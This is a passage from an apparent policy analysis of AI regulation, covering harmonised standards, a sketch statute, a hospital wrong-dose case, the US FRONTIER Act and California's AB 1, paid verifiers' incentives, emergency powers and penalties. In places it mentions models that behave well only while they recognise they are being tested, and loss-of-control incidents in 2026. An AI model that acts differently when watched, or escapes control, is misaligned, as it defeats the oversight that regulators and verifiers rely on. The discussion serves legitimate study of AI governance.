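The standard should not set a single number, because it covers both exam marking and policing, and a level suitable for one would make no sense for the other. Legislators could instead have a public regulator set limits for particular uses where harm is measurable. A standard can also go further than listing management tasks. CEN-CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, offers objective criteria for deciding whether a protective measure adequately deals with a weakness.

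These European drafts also focus on providers. A hospital that wants a recognised standard for its own use of AI has to use NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001, and neither specifies how long a doctor needs to check an AI-generated draft.

### What is missing for catastrophic risk

No harmonised standard covers general-purpose models, and the European Parliament's researchers report that the Commission had not requested one by October 2026. The Commission instead points developers to the Code of Practice. Following the Code does not create a presumption of conformity, and each developer that signs it still defines its own acceptable level of risk.

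In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues suggested that developers might later have to avoid large jumps in ability between model generations, but gave no unit for measuring a jump. They described such practices as undeveloped, and a law requiring them today would still have to define adequate compliance.

Part of the difficulty is the number of tests required. If a product makes no errors in *n* independent tests, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that fewer than one draft in 10,000 contains a wrong dose, the notes company would therefore need about 30,000 drafts without an error. Checking that many is a lot of work, but hospitals produce enough drafts to make it possible.

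Suppose the public would accept at most a one-in-a-million chance each year that a model helps cause a pandemic. By the same reasoning, a developer would need three million years without a pandemic to show from experience that its model meets that limit. A standard for catastrophic risk therefore has to measure warning signs, such as whether untrained people complete a harmless laboratory task more often when the model helps them.

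A usable standard of that kind would need four things:

- a test that independent laboratories can repeat with similar results;
- a score at which the developer must act;
- evidence of how far each safeguard reduces the danger;
- a rule for what the developer may do with the model before release.

Such a standard looks most feasible for hacking. UK AISI already counts how often a model completes an attack on its simulated company network. A regulator could restrict any model that succeeds in more than three of ten attempts to vetted customers. In the July 2026 tests, that rule would have covered the best private models, which succeeded six or seven times, but not Kimi K3, which succeeded once.

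Choosing the number three would be a political judgement about how much risk to accept. The number would also need frequent review, because restricting a model achieves little once anyone can download an equally capable one. For deception, there isn't even a reliable test, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only until it ends. Regulators could still use a high score to justify restrictions, but they could not treat a low score as proof that the model was safe.

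### A short statute

A legislature could use existing standards while acknowledging that they leave some questions open. In the following sketch, "developer" means either a company that trains a model or one that builds a product on it, and each is the developer of the part it made.

1. **Developers.** A developer must take reasonable steps to find and reduce serious harm that its model or product could foreseeably cause. This duty starts before anyone uses the model or product, including inside the company, and lasts as long as the developer supplies or uses it.
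2. **Deployers.** An organisation that uses an AI system in its work must keep to the system's stated limits, give competent people the time and authority to check its output, and stop using it if it appears to be causing serious harm.
3. **Information.** A developer must tell its direct customers about test results, known failures and changes that they need to know about to meet their own duties. A customer must report serious errors to its supplier within five days, and the supplier must pass them on to any other company that could correct them.
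4. **Standards.** The regulator may recognise a standard for any of these duties for up to three years. A company that follows it has met the part of the duty that the standard covers, unless evidence shows otherwise. Where people can measure a harm, the regulator sets the highest acceptable rate after public consultation.

The first three sections state principles, so they can apply before any standard is ready. The fourth borrows the EU's presumption but adds an expiry date, so the regulator has to review old standards. It also has a public body decide what harm is acceptable. A standards committee would still decide how to count wrong doses, which its experts are qualified to do.

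The regulator might have no adequate standard to recognise for catastrophic risks. Developers would then have no presumption to rely on, and officials would have to judge their precautions directly, much as Schuett and colleagues recommend. For such risks, a legislature could limit the first section to companies above a chosen size, or add specific rules where good practice is already clear, for instance on protecting model weights.

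### After the wrong dose

Suppose the statute is in force and the notes product writes 30,000 drafts a day that mention a dose. The regulator has set a limit of one wrong dose in 10,000 drafts, measured before a doctor reads them. In March the notes company tests the product and finds a rate of 0.4 in 10,000, or about one wrong dose a day across all the hospitals that use the product.

In May the developer updates the model. The new version writes better summaries but misplaces decimal points more often. The developer knows this from its own tests but doesn't tell the notes company. The rate of wrong doses rises to 4 in 10,000, or 12 a day. In June a doctor signs a draft with ten times the dose she dictated, and the patient is seriously injured.

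The developer broke the third section, because its customer needed to know about the decimal points. An investigator could establish this from the test report and the company's messages. It is less certain whether the developer also broke the first section. It tested the update, and the trade-off might have been reasonable for most of its customers, so the regulator would have to ask how much it would have cost to correct the fault or keep the old version available for medical products.

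**The notes company** has a certificate for a recognised process standard and can show that it followed its procedures. If the law contained only that standard, the company might be safe. But its error rate is four times the limit in the fourth section, which defeats the presumption for the product's accuracy. The lack of any warning about the update would be a weak excuse by June, because twelve wrong doses a day should have shown up in the company's own monitoring within a week or two.

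**The hospital** had to give its doctors time to check the drafts. If, according to its records, the doctor had to approve 40 drafts in ten minutes, or one every 15 seconds, the hospital broke the second section. If she had enough time but missed the error, the hospital might have met its duty. It would still have to report the error within five days so the notes company could warn the other 199 hospitals.

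These findings don't determine how much each party should pay the patient. A court could treat the breaches as evidence of carelessness and divide the compensation accordingly, or the legislature could let the patient recover the full amount from any one party and leave the companies to work out their shares.

The case would change if the notes company had downloaded an open-weight model from a foreign developer. The new version would reach patients only because the company chose to install it, and the regulator could not force any supplier to provide test results. The company would therefore have to test the new version itself before switching. If it couldn't, it should keep the old version.

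## Checking compliance, and what it costs

The wrong-dose case depended on a test report that the developer had not shared. A regulator might learn of such a report from the developer's own declaration, an auditor the developer hires, a government-licensed private verifier, or the regulator's own inspectors.

Illinois is the only American jurisdiction that requires AI developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices, according to Dunne. Two pending bills would go further. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026, H.R. 9925) would add licensed verifiers for the largest developers. California's AB 1, introduced on 7 December 2026, would place state-assigned evaluators inside the companies, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026).

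| Check | Who chooses and pays the checker | What the checker can see | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own declaration, as for most high-risk uses in the EU | The company | Everything, if it looks | A penalty, if officials find out |
| A hired auditor, as in Illinois and for "large" developers in the FRONTIER Act | The company | In the FRONTIER Act, the records, staff and systems the audit reasonably needs | A published report, which officials can use in a lawsuit |
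| A licensed verifier, as for "very large" developers in the FRONTIER Act | The company, from among licence holders | The same, with continuing access | A report to the government and recommended corrections |
| Government inspectors or state-assigned evaluators, as in the EU and AB 1 | The government chooses; taxpayers or company fees can pay | Whatever the law lets them demand | Orders, fines or a suspension |

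### The federal proposals

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would require any developer with a frontier model and more than $500 million in revenue to hire a licensed *independent verification organisation*, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office. In July, the two representatives introduced a revised version of the draft's frontier rules as the FRONTIER Act.

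The FRONTIER Act has two size classes for companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. A large developer, together with its affiliates, has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. A very large developer has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

Large developers would need a yearly audit to check whether they had followed their own safety framework. The auditor and the developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee could not depend on the result. Very large developers would also need a verifier to judge whether the framework was good enough. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether a model helps novices make a pathogen. The auditor would check that the developer ran the test, while the verifier would also ask whether the test could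 detect the danger.

The verifier would report at least every six months:

1. It sends its findings to the company and the Department of Commerce at the same time, so the company cannot edit them first.
2. Within 14 days, the company tells the verifier how it will respond to the recommended corrections.
3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate.
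4. Within 30 days of the original report, the company sends its response and the opinion to the department and publishes the report, with redactions where it can justify them.

If the verifier learned that an earlier conclusion was wrong, it would have seven days to report the error. It would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce.

The bill penalises companies for failing to hire a verifier, grant access or submit the required documents, but not directly for rejecting the verifier's advice. It leaves later regulations to specify when corrections become compulsory. Without such regulations, a developer could receive a damning opinion, publish it and continue as before, unless the danger was imminent enough for an emergency order.

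The standard is also weak, because mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $5 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm would be $5 billion, so the model would pass. Read literally, the definition would not require a $100 million precaution that could remove the whole risk, although Shavell's rule of minimising the total cost of harm and care would.

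The bill's reporting requirements for developers improve on those in the state laws. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt. The developer would have 72 hours to report either one, and members of the public could submit reports too.

### Emergency powers

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the training, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. The developer could request a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on fresh findings.

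By default, an order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its output. This would prevent a developer from avoiding a suspension by distilling the model into a smaller one.

Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except to hear constitutional claims. A mistaken order lasting 45 days would cost a company $225 million if the model earned $5 million a day. That is a serious cost, but requiring a court's permission first could leave a dangerous model running while the court considered the case.

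The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophe. If officials gave that reason for a restriction like the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models, they would have to follow the procedure, including its hearings and deadlines.

California's AB 1 would give the state's Office of Emergency Services comparable powers. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), the office could suspend a model's training, use or release. Developers would have to assess catastrophic risks before using a model internally and report critical incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were in imminent danger. Bauer-Kahan's office says the bill would cover the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026, which may have fallen outside the current law.

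Another California bill, SB 27, would require developers to report each month how they divided their computing power among research, safety and serving customers. An independent party would verify the figures, and the state could then limit the share that went to research.

### When the company pays its checker

A verifier that displeases a developer may lose the contract. Both federal proposals let the developer choose its verifier, and the FRONTIER Act does not stop the developer from hiring a different one the next year. The bill requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry, but there are only a few very large developers, so one client could provide much of a verifier's income.

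A verifier can gain from leniency when the dangers it misses are unlikely to be discovered. Suppose, using invented figures, that a verifier expects to earn $100 million from one developer over the life of their contract, and $300 million from all its clients. A critical report would create a 50 per cent chance of losing that developer, an expected loss of $50 million. A lenient report could lose the verifier its licence and all its business, but if only one missed danger in ten were discovered, the expected loss would be $30 million. If officials repeated enough assessments to catch half of such failures, the expected loss from leniency would be $150 million, and the verifier would do better to report honestly.

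The FRONTIER Act would let the Department of Commerce order such repeat assessments. It would also protect a verifier's licence if the verifier had identified a problem and recommended an adequate correction, but the developer ignored it. This gives verifiers a reason to document problems. However, the Act would also protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, so a careless verifier would have little to fear except losing its licence.

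AB 1 deals with the conflict by having the state assign the evaluator. The developer could not replace a critical evaluator with a friendlier one, although an evaluator might still hope for a job at the company later. California has also begun to regulate evaluators. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that Governor Newsom signed two laws in September, one setting standards for verification organisations and one creating a registry of evaluators. More than 200 researchers and evaluators had signed a letter calling for standards to protect evaluators' independence.

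### Competing private regulators

Supporters of private verification think government would be worse at checking compliance. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that a central regulator is unlikely to adapt quickly enough. He proposes that the government instead authorise several private bodies, which would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models.

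Competition could reveal better methods, since nobody yet knows how to test reliably for deception. But developers and their certifiers would benefit from an easy certificate, and the people harmed by misuse have no say in the choice. Ball includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, but under his plan the public would still give up some rights to sue before anyone has shown that certification works. A small developer that couldn't afford certification would also remain open to lawsuits that its larger rivals no longer faced.

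The FRONTIER Act keeps the competing verifiers but makes them compulsory for the largest companies, and it gives the legal protection to the verifier instead of the developer. King praises the act in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* for not writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, a group that advocates independent verification, also supports it. Ball was a fellow at both Fathom and King's employer, the Foundation for American Innovation, when he wrote his proposal, so these endorsements are not independent of it.

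The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield also wants private companies to compete to develop better ways of regulating AI. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) argues that governments know little about frontier models beyond what companies choose to disclose. She would therefore begin with a national registry, where developers would confidentially report a model's size, training data, test results and known risks, without having to meet any safety standard.

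Her registry would also make customers help with enforcement. A hospital or bank that bought access to an unregistered model could face a penalty, as an employer can for hiring someone without permission to work. Officials could stop lawful sales of a dangerous model by suspending its registration, though criminals would ignore the registry. The registry could also give a government some influence over foreign developers, which need domestic customers. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads an open-weight model for its own use should also have to check that it is registered. If so, the rule could apply to companies such as Airbnb, which run Chinese models without buying anything from the models' developers.

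The FRONTIER Act includes a much more limited registry. Large developers would have to name their owners and contacts, but customers would have no duty to check that a developer had registered.

### A company's report and an outsider's

In November 2026 the evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the company had understated how much its research was accelerating. In a separate assessment based on internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI's help with the research probably explained most of the speedup.

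This is good evidence for outside checks, since Anthropic's own report had given too low an estimate of something that matters to how quickly regulators need to act. It is weaker evidence that private verification works when a company resists it, because Anthropic agreed to give METR the data, and a developer with more to hide could have refused.

Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason, but outsiders can't judge it. The FRONTIER Act would still let a developer redact the public version of a verifier's report to protect trade secrets or security, but officials could demand the full text and review redactions they considered too broad.

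### Where federal power would end

The Great American AI Act draft would also stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes its definition of development as "acts performed or directed by a developer prior to its deployment". This would leave regulation before deployment to Congress, though states could still regulate what happens afterwards. The federal duties on transparency and verification would also expire after three years.

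The FRONTIER Act would limit state law by subject, barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside verification or incident reporting. Unlike the draft's bar, it has no expiry date. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the bar's targets, though a court might ask whether duties already in force are "new".

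| State rule | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors must check AI-written notes | Allowed | Allowed |
| Developers must publish safety frameworks | Barred for three years, at least before deployment | Barred, if the duty counts as "new" |
| The state assigns evaluators to developers, as in AB 1 | Barred before deployment | Barred |
| The state can suspend a model's training, as in AB 1 | Barred | Unclear, because suspension is not a listed subject |
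| A notes company must test its fine-tuned model for dose errors before sale | Unclear, if the company counts as the model's developer | Probably allowed, because the bar mainly concerns catastrophic risk |
| An injured patient can sue for negligence | Allowed | Allowed |

Under the draft, a state could order hospitals to check AI-written notes more carefully, but it could not make the developer fix misplaced decimal points before releasing an update. States would therefore have a reason to put duties on deployers even where the developer could prevent the harm more cheaply. In Laufer and colleagues' game, a weak rule that applies only to the downstream company can also lead the developer to do less about safety.

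Updates make it difficult to separate development from deployment by time. A developer may keep training a model that hospitals already use. A state could treat this as maintenance of a deployed product, while the developer could call it development of the next version. Models that a developer uses only internally raise the same problem.

Supporters of a federal law want to spare developers from rules that differ by state. Dunne's analysis weakens that argument, because the three state laws already share their scope, definitions and main duties, and companies are likely to follow the strictest common standard. The argument would be stronger if California passed AB 1. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, reports that the bill would lower the compute threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25, which would give California a different threshold from New York and Illinois.

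None of these proposals is law. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the Great American AI Act within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees in July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The bill will lapse when the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs has also published an outline of another bill, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

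### What companies would pay

Trahan's summaries of the federal proposals and Bauer-Kahan's summary of AB 1 include no estimates of compliance costs, so anyone claiming that these rules would be cheap or ruinous needs evidence that the bills' sponsors have not supplied. The bills' size thresholds do at least show how large a burden a given cost would be for different companies.

Suppose outside verification cost a developer $20 million a year, including staff time. The smallest company that needed a verifier under the FRONTIER Act would be spending about $3.3 billion a year on AI development, so verification would add 0.6 per cent. AB 1's strictest duties would begin when a company spends $100 million a year on frontier research. A company at that threshold paying the same amount for its evaluator would see its costs rise by 20 per cent. AB 1 would therefore need a cheaper form of checking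 for companies near the threshold, or public money to pay for it.

Each deployer's costs are smaller than a developer's, but they add up across many deployers. If ten developers each spent $20 million a year and 100,000 deployers each spent $5,000 on a yearly assessment, developers would spend $200 million in total and deployers $500 million. The value of the larger sum would depend on whether the assessments found problems that developers could not. An assessment that only repeated the developer's documentation would waste money, but one that compared a bank's loan refusals between groups might find bias that nobody else could see.

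### Penalties and revenue

The federal proposals would count each day of a violation separately, which could raise the total far above California's maximum.

| Maximum penalty, if a violation lasts a year | Total | Share of $10 billion in revenue | Share of $50 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53: $1 million per violation, counted once | $1 million | 0.01% | 0.002% |
| FRONTIER Act, failure to register: $10,000 a day | $3.65 million | 0.04% | 0.007% |
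| FRONTIER Act, most other duties: $1 million a day | $365 million | 3.65% | 0.73% |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order: $10 million a day | $3.65 billion | 36.5% | 7.3% |

Daily fines would give a company a strong reason to end a continuing violation, such as operating without a verifier. They would do less to deter a breach that was over in a day, and a fixed amount matters less as a company grows. The EU avoids the second problem by setting its maximum fine as a share of turnover. Under the FRONTIER Act, people who wilfully broke an emergency order could also go to prison for up to ten years, which a company can't treat as a business expense.

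### Would regulation protect large companies?

Critics such as Perault say that rules on building models favour large companies over start-ups. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, replies that the bill's spending thresholds would limit it to a handful of companies and not affect start-ups (quoted in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Mowshowitz likewise says that the significant restrictions in the California bills would apply only to frontier developers, and he expects those restrictions to put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage.

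This is a good answer for a company that builds products on someone else's model. It is less complete for a challenger that wants to train its own frontier model, because crossing a threshold would sharply raise the challenger's costs. The FRONTIER Act limits that jump by starting with an audit and requiring a verifier only for much larger companies. AB 1's lower threshold would cover more challengers, and more of the developers that might build a dangerous model cheaply.

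Because the FRONTIER Act protects small companies, a start-up that had spent $2 billion on AI but taken in less than $50 million over three years would need neither an audit nor a verifier, however capable its model was. AB 1 would cover that start-up because it counts spending without requiring revenue. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If training became more efficient, as it did between Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5, only Congress could extend the law to the developers of cheaper models.

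### Who would check the checkers

Licensed verifiers reduce how much testing a government has to do, but officials still have to judge whether the verifiers are competent. The Great American AI Act draft would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that would license them. The center could also charge fees and pay technical experts more than the normal government scale. Half of each year's money would support 100 specialists at $500,000 each, including their equipment.

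That would be far more than existing enforcers have. The European AI Office's evaluation unit started enforcement with 36 people, and Colorado budgeted for less than half of one full-time position. The comparison is rough, since Colorado's attorney general mainly has to pursue violations, while the AI Office may have to evaluate models itself.

The FRONTIER Act gives the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post that appears only in the bill's definitions. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises the bill for this. The bill authorises no budget, and the fees it charges developers would cover only the registry.

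Within 180 days, the Under Secretary would have to write rules for safety frameworks, for verifiers and for deciding when a changed model needs a new assessment. The office would then have to license verifiers and review every incident report from developers. It would probably give the lowest priority to repeating verifiers' assessments, although the risk of a repeat assessment is one of the few things that would deter verifiers from writing lenient reports.
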